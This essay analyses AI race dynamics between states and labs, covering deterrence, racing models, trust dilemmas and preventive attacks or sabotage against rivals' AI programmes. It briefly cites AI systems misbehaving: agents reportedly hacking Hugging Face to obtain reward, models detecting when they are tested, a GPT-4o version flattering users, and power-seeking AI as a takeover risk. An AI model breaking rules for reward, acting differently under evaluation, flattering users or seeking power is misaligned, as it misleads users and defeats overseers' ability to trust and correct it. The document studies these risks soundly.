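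Speed may be a bigger threat to deterrence than cost. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said the outcome depends on whether AI creates military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. But the Navy never came close to being able to find them all. Rivals would notice if a country filled the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice better software for analysing data the country already collected, and so might not know they needed to respond.

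In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worry that the United States itself would adapt too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They recommend preparing many different ways to deliver nuclear weapons, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all, though they admit this could start an arms race.

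Deterrence could also fail even if every submarine stayed intact. Generous and colleagues point out that an attacker might use a cyberweapon or a slow-acting biological weapon and leave its victim unsure whom to punish. Fearon's argument is mainly about invasion, where the attacker's identity would be obvious.

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might take dangerous steps to keep it. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could let more people order a launch, or set its weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to stop them. Both steps would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Fear of losing its deterrent could even give the state a motive to strike first.

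Fearon's argument is convincing for a state that has a varied arsenal, sees the danger coming and has years to prepare. It is weaker for a state that has few weapons or whose rival makes a sudden breakthrough in secret.

### If deterrence holds

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the winner of the AGI race would then not "rule the world". It could still gain a great deal, because nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since few believed the United States would risk its own cities for Ukraine. A country with AGI might therefore win proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea.

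A related problem is the stability-instability paradox. If both sides consider nuclear war too dangerous to start, smaller wars may seem safer to fight. That may be a mistake, because smaller wars can escalate. *Revisiting the Stability-Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare* notes that neither Kenneth Waltz nor Robert Jervis, two leading theorists of nuclear deterrence, was confident that states could control escalation.

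AI might not make such wars easy to win, either. Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender once more than one state had it, because attackers have to cross ground while exposed to better sensors and weapons. The risk of hidden cyberattacks might also make states less willing to start complex operations, since they could never be sure their own systems would work.

### Destructive weapons in more hands

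Fearon expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups. He thinks that if AI let anyone make a deadly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries slightly less about states, because they can deter one another and would struggle to protect their own populations from such a weapon. So far, small groups have had difficulty producing and delivering biological and chemical weapons on a large scale, and experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI allowed small groups to threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might only reflect the technology at the time.

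Fearon also worries about subversion. He doubts that AI could persuade most of a country to believe whatever the AI's owner wanted. He thinks many competing propaganda campaigns would more likely leave people less willing to trust anyone, making it harder for governments and societies to act together, including against the dangers of AI. The United States and China might cooperate to keep biological weapons out of private hands, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But monitoring would be much harder, because the same research produces medicines. Fearon expects even less cooperation against propaganda.

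Smaller wars could add to these dangers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Its null hypothesis is that such conflicts are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power war, and the alternative is that their importance is within a factor of ten of it. The paper breaks the question into three hypotheses: that smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI.

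In one of their models, Kempkey and colleagues estimate the rate of great-power war by multiplying the rate of smaller conflicts by the share that draw in great powers, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody defuses. As a made-up example, suppose there are 60 conflicts, great powers join 10 per cent of them on opposing sides, and 5 per cent of these escalate. The expected number of great-power wars is 0.03 if diplomats defuse 90 per cent of the escalations, and doubles to 0.06 if they defuse only 80 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make escalations harder to defuse by spreading disinformation and leaving leaders less time to decide. By their count, no Cold War proxy conflict became a great-power war, but they attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful that an AGI power could fight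 proxy wars without greatly raising the risk of all-out nuclear war.

Kempkey and colleagues model terrorism as the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate and severity. They expect wars to teach armed groups practical skills that open AI models cannot supply, such as how to evade countermeasures. So far, human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train with drones, but the attacks had already multiplied before those reports appeared.

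Their argument about loss of control is more speculative. They suggest that governments and armed groups under pressure might deploy unreliable AI systems too early, give them too much authority, and fail to notice when something goes wrong.

Kempkey and colleagues find the null hypothesis poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and treat loss of control as a priority for further research. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they cannot show that the risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of it. They judge how likely a risk is to rise, but not by how much, and they assume that smaller states and armed groups will get capable AI. The paper gives good reason to study smaller conflicts more closely, but it is weak evidence that they are nearly as dangerous as a war between great powers.

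## Why would rivals race, and what would the race do?

Nuclear deterrence might stop the winner of an AGI race from conquering its rivals, but the winner could still gain a great deal, and leaders who expect deterrence to fail have even more reason to get there first. A developer moves faster if it skips safety testing and protection against theft, because the staff who would do that work can make its system more capable instead. But if the system later causes a disaster, competitors who took more care may also suffer.

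### The price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

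A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, capabilities differ so much that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

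In an example with μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's capability. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 per cent of the time and succeeds in 80 per cent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to 0.32, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions.

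The cuts stop at a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

εse/μ = ε/n, or s = μ/(en).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the two-team case s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose complete safety.

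Knowledge of capabilities makes this case worse. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this case. Even the most capable team possible then takes only half the available precautions, and weaker teams take fewer. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves it with a score of 0.5, the most the runner-up could reach with no precautions.

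The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. When enmity is low, public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge, because the runner-up may prefer to let a more careful leader win.

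Nobody can measure e or μ for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also gives teams no way to observe and match each other's precautions, and it treats all teams as equally inclined to take risks, which real ones are not. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 40 per cent.

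There is some evidence that companies behave as the model predicts. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new AI model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change but doubts that they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

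### Three dangers of a race between states

Supporters of a national race usually argue that losing would be worse than taking these risks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that this argument rests on two assumptions that also make the race self-defeating. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid a race.

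If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a reason to stop the project by force. The United States could race without much risk of war if China failed to see what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese rival to beat. The United States could try to hide its progress, but the project would need data centres and electricity on a scale that is hard to conceal. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare time for safety. Good security could make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to use force. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

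The danger of losing control does not depend on what a rival does. Developers might reward an AI system for the wrong thing, or the system might behave well in training for reasons that later lead it to behave differently. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. They add that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI might not succeed in taking power.

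Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. A state could gain such an advantage only if AI improved very rapidly, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. Rapid improvement would leave developers little time to work out how to control each new system. A system that could overpower the world's armies would also be the worst one to lose control of. This argument is the strongest part of their case because it holds even if no rival ever attacks. They also warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions as well as its enemies.

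Rendall and colleagues also list three risks. Two of them, war and loss of control, are the same, but the third is that the United States might lose the race. At most one country can win, and a race that provoked China into trying harder would make an American defeat more likely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that racing can make AI safer, because a country well ahead can give up part of its lead to take precautions. A model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its highest, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team 0.6 ahead takes twice the precautions of one 0.3 ahead. But followers have so far matched the best AI models within about six months, and a rival that started racing in earnest might narrow the gap further. The leading government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see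 little sign that the Trump administration does.

### Would both sides hold back if they could?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. In their illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever

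10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 12 per cent likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman infer from this that a treaty could work without perfect inspections.

This result is sensitive to the payoff for a state that holds back alone. In the example it gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get in a race. If being at a superintelligent rival's mercy were instead worth −20, the state would have to be 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too before it did so itself. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race is nearly as bad as defeat, because it may end in war or loss of control, but the strength of this reply depends on how likely leaders think those outcomes are.

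If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each side would do best to race whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. RAND published a model in 2025 that treats the race to AGI this way, and suggested that incentives will favour speed until governments can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

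Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each tries to sabotage the other. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition fiercer. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. But that threat is weaker if one breakthrough could make the cheat too powerful to punish.

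In Root's analysis, cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems with the wrong goals. The two governments' incentives therefore depend partly on what they believe about AI. A leader who puts the risk of losing control at 1 per cent may think superintelligence is worth pursuing alone, while one who puts it at 30 per cent may not want to build it even if nobody else is trying.

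Katzke and Futerman give an example between these extremes. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds one. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to wait.

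Some steps would help even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that finds a good way to control AI should share it with its rivals for the same reason. If precautions slowed developers down less, developers would have less to gain by skipping them.

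### Is a fast race or a slow one more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter appears alongside Brundage's, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma gets worse when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and AI progress is hard to observe from outside. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

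Kreps therefore thinks that moving quickly could be safer if governments and companies can roughly judge each other's progress from published test results and computing power use. She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings. A government might use it to predict how a rival would react to a blockade, for example, and rivals whose systems made similar predictions would be less likely to surprise each other. She concedes that shared systems could spread the same mistake to everyone who relied on them.

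Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it encourages developers to cut corners and leaves governments no time to adapt. After 1945, nuclear powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other in a crisis, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Part of their disagreement is about dates. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the long wait that worries Kreps will not happen. Since then, AI systems have progressed on tasks that take people days, which fits his view better than hers. But they are still weak at work that needs judgement, so the transition could take longer.

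Kreps's case also depends on openness, which competition tends to discourage. Anthropic's redaction of evidence that might help other developers is a small example. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capability often increases the risk of a disaster. Both arguments could be right, because publishing capabilities might make a war through miscalculation less likely but also tempt a close follower to take fewer precautions. Developers could reduce this trade-off by making their precautions visible along with their capabilities.

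Brundage fears four kinds of crisis: a pre-emptive war, a biological or cyber attack that AI makes easier, a loss of control over an AI system, and a "flash war". He takes the last idea from the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In a flash war, one side's automated defences might treat an ambiguous movement as an attack and respond, and the other side's systems would respond in turn before anyone understood what was happening. A telephone hotline between leaders might be too slow to help.

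The bargaining model of war does not cover a flash war, because nobody decides that fighting is better than a deal. People could also cause one by approving whatever their AI advisers recommended. In 2025, Brundage saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare.

How bad a flash war could get depends on which weapons are automated. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, which would give leaders a chance to stop a flash war before it turned nuclear. But the agreement does not cover drones or cyberweapons, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, given the precedent of Dead Hand. They allow that AI might judge a crisis more rationally than frightened people would, but an adversary could learn to manipulate it.

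### Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American leaders often talk as if they were in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump declared in 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That September he played down calls for a slowdown, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and suggested that the only restraint AI needed was a smart president. His administration also opposes regulation, arguing that it would help competitors.

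Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He later asked for a slower pace, which fits both kinds of game, because in each a competitor can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. The government's refusal fits a prisoner's dilemma better, but the administration might also have refused because it doubts the danger.

American policy has been less consistent than the speeches. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country that believed the first to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be very unlikely to let its main rival buy the chips needed to build it.

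Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and strict technology controls that accompanied the race for nuclear weapons. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if the government treats their products as essential to national security.

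This evidence counts against a large, open Chinese effort, but it cannot rule out a secret one. China may also be holding back because it lacks chips and money, and if so, it could start racing once it has more of them. The race between companies is better documented than the one between governments.

A false belief could start a race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government wrongly believes there is a 5 per cent chance that China will hold back, so it chooses to race. Once China sees this, it has reason to race too.

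## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

A government that expects to lose a race to AGI could start a preventive war, attacking its rival's data centres, power supply or researchers while the two sides are still roughly equal. Powell showed that a large and fast enough shift in power can cause war even if each side knows the other's exact strength, aims and expected losses from fighting.

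### War without misjudgement

Suppose A and B are dividing something that yields a benefit of 1 in each of ten periods, or 10 in total. A is about to build far better AI than B. If B attacks in the first period, it has an even chance of winning everything. If it waits, its chance falls to one in ten and stays there. B's losses from fighting equal a tenth of whatever is still at stake.

Attacking at once is worth

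0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

to B. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it in the first period is the whole benefit of that period, which is 1. After that, B could fight for the remaining 9, but a war would be worth only 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 = 0. A then has no reason to give B anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, and B attacks.

If the war does as much damage to A as to B, A also expects 4, and the war destroys the other 2. Both would prefer 5 each, but a commitment problem prevents that deal. A would willingly promise B half of every period's benefit, but both know that from the second period on A would do better by breaking the promise.

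The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance of winning fell from 50 to 10 per cent in even steps over the ten periods, A could avoid war by giving B 80 per cent of the first period's benefit, 71 per cent of the second's, and so on down to nothing in the last, for a total of 4. B could rely on receiving each share because it would still be strong enough at that point to make war worse for A than giving up the share.

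Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips may be another example. A state that gave up chips to avoid a war would be weaker when its rival made the next demand, so it might prefer to fight rather than give them up.

Economic growth has seldom shifted power between states quickly, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. An intelligence explosion could be an exception, but only if armies and factories could use the new AI systems about as fast as laboratories produced them.

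### How likely is an attack?

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). They analyse three scenarios in which fear of a shift in power could lead to military action, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

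Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised paper: the kind of shift leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that the first country to get there will stay ahead. They would also have to believe that they could stop the rival by force without starting a general war that might ruin them anyway. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which supports the low estimate.

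A state that was behind might have good reasons not to attack. It would have to start a war over a forecast, and IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States get to AGI first and then put it to better use. In that case, an attack could destroy the American research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory.

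A state that already had AGI would know much more about what it was fighting over than a state without it, and might be able to use AGI to plan the attack and limit the retaliation. An attack to keep a monopoly therefore looks more plausible than an attack by a state without AGI, but this comparison is less certain than the estimate that either is unlikely. A state with a monopoly is already winning and has a lot to lose. Unless AGI protected it well against nuclear retaliation, it would be risking its cities to prolong an advantage it could enjoy for a while without fighting. A state that is behind has less to lose, and Mueller cites Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation that ended in disaster.

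The revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still rates war as improbable, but it compares the two motives for preventive "attacks" rather than for preventive war. The distinction matters because a cyberattack on a training run might never lead to war.

A state's decision to attack would depend heavily on what its leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory in a major war difficult, and that preventive conflict should be unlikely if policymakers agree. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that advisers who convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely, but that few people would defend keeping leaders uninformed. Mueller advises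 a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that the US government has less influence over these beliefs than the AI companies, which attract investment by making large claims.

Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If he is right, the shift in power would be closer to the gradual version of the worked case, in which the two sides can keep the peace. Recent progress makes AGI before the 2030s look more likely than it did when he wrote in 2025, but his argument about slow absorption does not depend on the date.

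### What states did about rivals' nuclear weapons

The closest precedents are decisions about whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Date | Possible attacker and target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | United States and Soviet Union | The United States did not attack; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| 1963–64 | United States and China | The United States considered an attack; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
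| 1969 | Soviet Union and China | Soviet officials hinted at a strike but did not carry one out |
| 1981 | Israel and Iraq | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
| 1994 | United States and North Korea | The United States planned a strike but made a deal; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| 2003 | United States and Iraq | The United States and its allies invaded, and found no active nuclear weapons programme |
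| 2007 | Israel and Syria | Israel bombed a reactor |
| 2025 | Israel, the United States and Iran | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). But the United States held back, even while it had a monopoly on the bomb. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. China had a few nuclear weapons by 1969, and North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in 1994. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not threaten their attackers with anything comparable.

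A conflict between the United States and China would be more like the cases in which nobody attacked, since both have nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. That supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the probability of war. A state with a monopoly also does not always fight to keep it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although it had few bombs then and did not expect a Soviet one so soon.

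The cases also show the limits of an attack. Iraq expanded its secret weapons work after the 1981 strike. Suppose, in the worked case, that B can only delay A's rise, that B loses 1 by striking, and that B keeps half of each period's benefit until A recovers. The strike is then worthwhile only if the delay lasts more than two periods. Destroying one data centre might delay an AI developer only briefly, because the developer can keep copies of its models in several places, whereas a reactor is a single large target.

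Eight chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into the country, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, but the example suggests that limited attacks on AI facilities are more plausible than an invasion or a missile campaign.

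### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the possibility of limited attacks could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that wanted sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so would not try. The rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to get out of control. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs and, if necessary, bomb data centres.

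Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A government project in a remote American desert, for example, would be visible to satellites and open to attack. To make the situation stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what the data centres are doing.

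In the worked case, B could use sabotage instead of war. Suppose each act of sabotage reduced B's payoff by 0.2 but delayed A's rise by one period, letting B keep half of that period's benefit. B would gain a net 0.3 each time, so its threat of sabotage would be credible. This depends on B finding the right target at the right moment, and on A not retaliating heavily.

The first of these conditions depends on what a state can learn about its rival's AI programme. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, since American laboratories probably can't keep Chinese spies out. However, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but can't detect a better algorithm. A government can also act on a threat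 that doesn't exist, as the invasion of Iraq shows. Fear of sabotage would give developers another reason to hide their work, which would make such mistakes more common.

The RAND essay adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. An early strike risks a war over a system that might have been harmless, while a late one may come after the project has already succeeded. The time between the two could be short. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that automating AI research might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a government that learned of a breakthrough six months late would have missed five years' worth of progress. The leader would also have a reason to hurry, because it might be able to finish before its rivals were sure enough to act.

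Escalation is the hardest of these problems to solve. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and according to the RAND essay, neither could destroy the other's without nuclear weapons. A few acts of sabotage would be possible but might not delay the project for long. A larger campaign could look like the start of a general war, especially if the same data centres served the armed forces. Announcing the steps in advance might reduce the confusion, though a state that knew exactly which actions would trigger a response could do everything short of them.

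Another weakness is that covert sabotage does not deter a victim that mistakes it for a technical fault, though it may delay the project. If the victim does identify the attacker, it may retaliate. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a description of how rivals might slow each other down than as a guarantee that no one would try for superintelligence.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

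Mueller asks how a country could discourage attacks on its own AI programme. He distinguishes denial, which makes an attack likely to fail; punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm in return; and reassurance, which makes peace more attractive.

To deny an attacker success, a country can hide its facilities, harden them against missiles and hackers, shoot down incoming weapons and spread the work over more sites. In the worked case, A's defences would have to cut B's chance of winning an immediate war from 50 to 20 per cent before B preferred peace. The country has to pay for its defences in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Denial also works badly against attackers who risk almost nothing, such as some hackers, because they may try even if the chance of success is tiny. Mueller notes that a country could destroy the enemy's means of attack first,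 but doing so could start the war it was trying to prevent.

Punishment costs less to prepare, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. In the worked case, B would keep the peace if its losses from war were more than 40 per cent of what was at stake, instead of 10 per cent. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that, so the threat is strong against a large, open attack. But few people would believe in a nuclear response to a damaged transformer, so the threat is weak against small attacks. Retaliating against the attacker's own AI programme may not be enough either, because a state that was losing the race might welcome damage to both programmes.

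As with nuclear deterrence, a state must also know who attacked it before it can punish them, and a cyberattack or an assassination may be impossible to trace. Mueller expects the attacks that are easiest to hide to do less damage. That limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because a small exchange can grow into a war.

His discussion of punishment conflicts with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want data centres far from cities so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. Moving data centres closer to civilians would make a threat to escalate more believable and so might prevent an attack, but if deterrence failed, the consequences would be much worse.

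Reassurance could include joint research, shared technology or more openness about what a country intends to do with AI. It could also mean leaving AI facilities deliberately vulnerable, so that the rival knew it could stop them. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, where many private companies own the facilities and some facilities duplicate others. Rivals also judge a country by its actions more than its words, so a country racing hard to win will find it difficult to look harmless.

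These approaches can conflict. Hardening facilities protects them from attack but removes a rival's means of stopping a project it fears. Sharing technology may reassure a rival while making it better at attacking. Mueller therefore favours steps that serve one purpose without harming the others, such as backup capacity and better methods for tracing cyberattacks.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this preference into a national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name recalls nuclear planning, in which a country with a second-strike capability can "ride out" an attack. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals build. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, however long that takes, and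 to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

Resilience makes an attack less rewarding. If the United States spread its computing over many protected sites, a rival that destroyed one would gain little time. American leaders would also be under less pressure to respond to the first sign of sabotage as though the whole programme were at risk.

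The second part of the strategy aims to reduce the shift in power itself. A country that could counter new weapons quickly would suffer a smaller drop in its chance of winning a war, so it would have less reason to attack a rival that got ahead. That is an advantage over plans that depend on staying in front. Keeping the drop small enough to prevent war would be demanding, though. In the worked case, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall suddenly from 50 per cent to anything below 43 per cent.

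The strategy does less to calm a rival that fears American AI. A well-protected American programme would be harder for China to stop, and China might be tempted to strike before the protection was complete. Such protection would also undermine mutual assured AI malfunction, which works only while each side can damage the other's projects. The two strategies differ because Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a state that nobody can stop, while Frelinger and Mueller worry most about the attacks that fear of such a state could provoke.

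### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They argue that restraint, their term for a policy of avoiding such "trampling", would serve American interests, because a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. The policy would have to cover private AI as well, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

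The usual way to make a promise believable is to send a costly signal, meaning an action that an insincere state would find too expensive. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost:

| Type of signal | When the state pays |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it later breaks its promise |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the payment by keeping its promise |

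Signals based on sunk or instalment costs cannot identify an honest leading state, however large the costs, because a dishonest one gains more from avoiding an attack. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a leading state that would keep its promise, and 100 to one that plans to dominate the world afterwards. Both will pay for a signal that costs less than 10, but only the dishonest state will pay for one that costs between 10 and 100.

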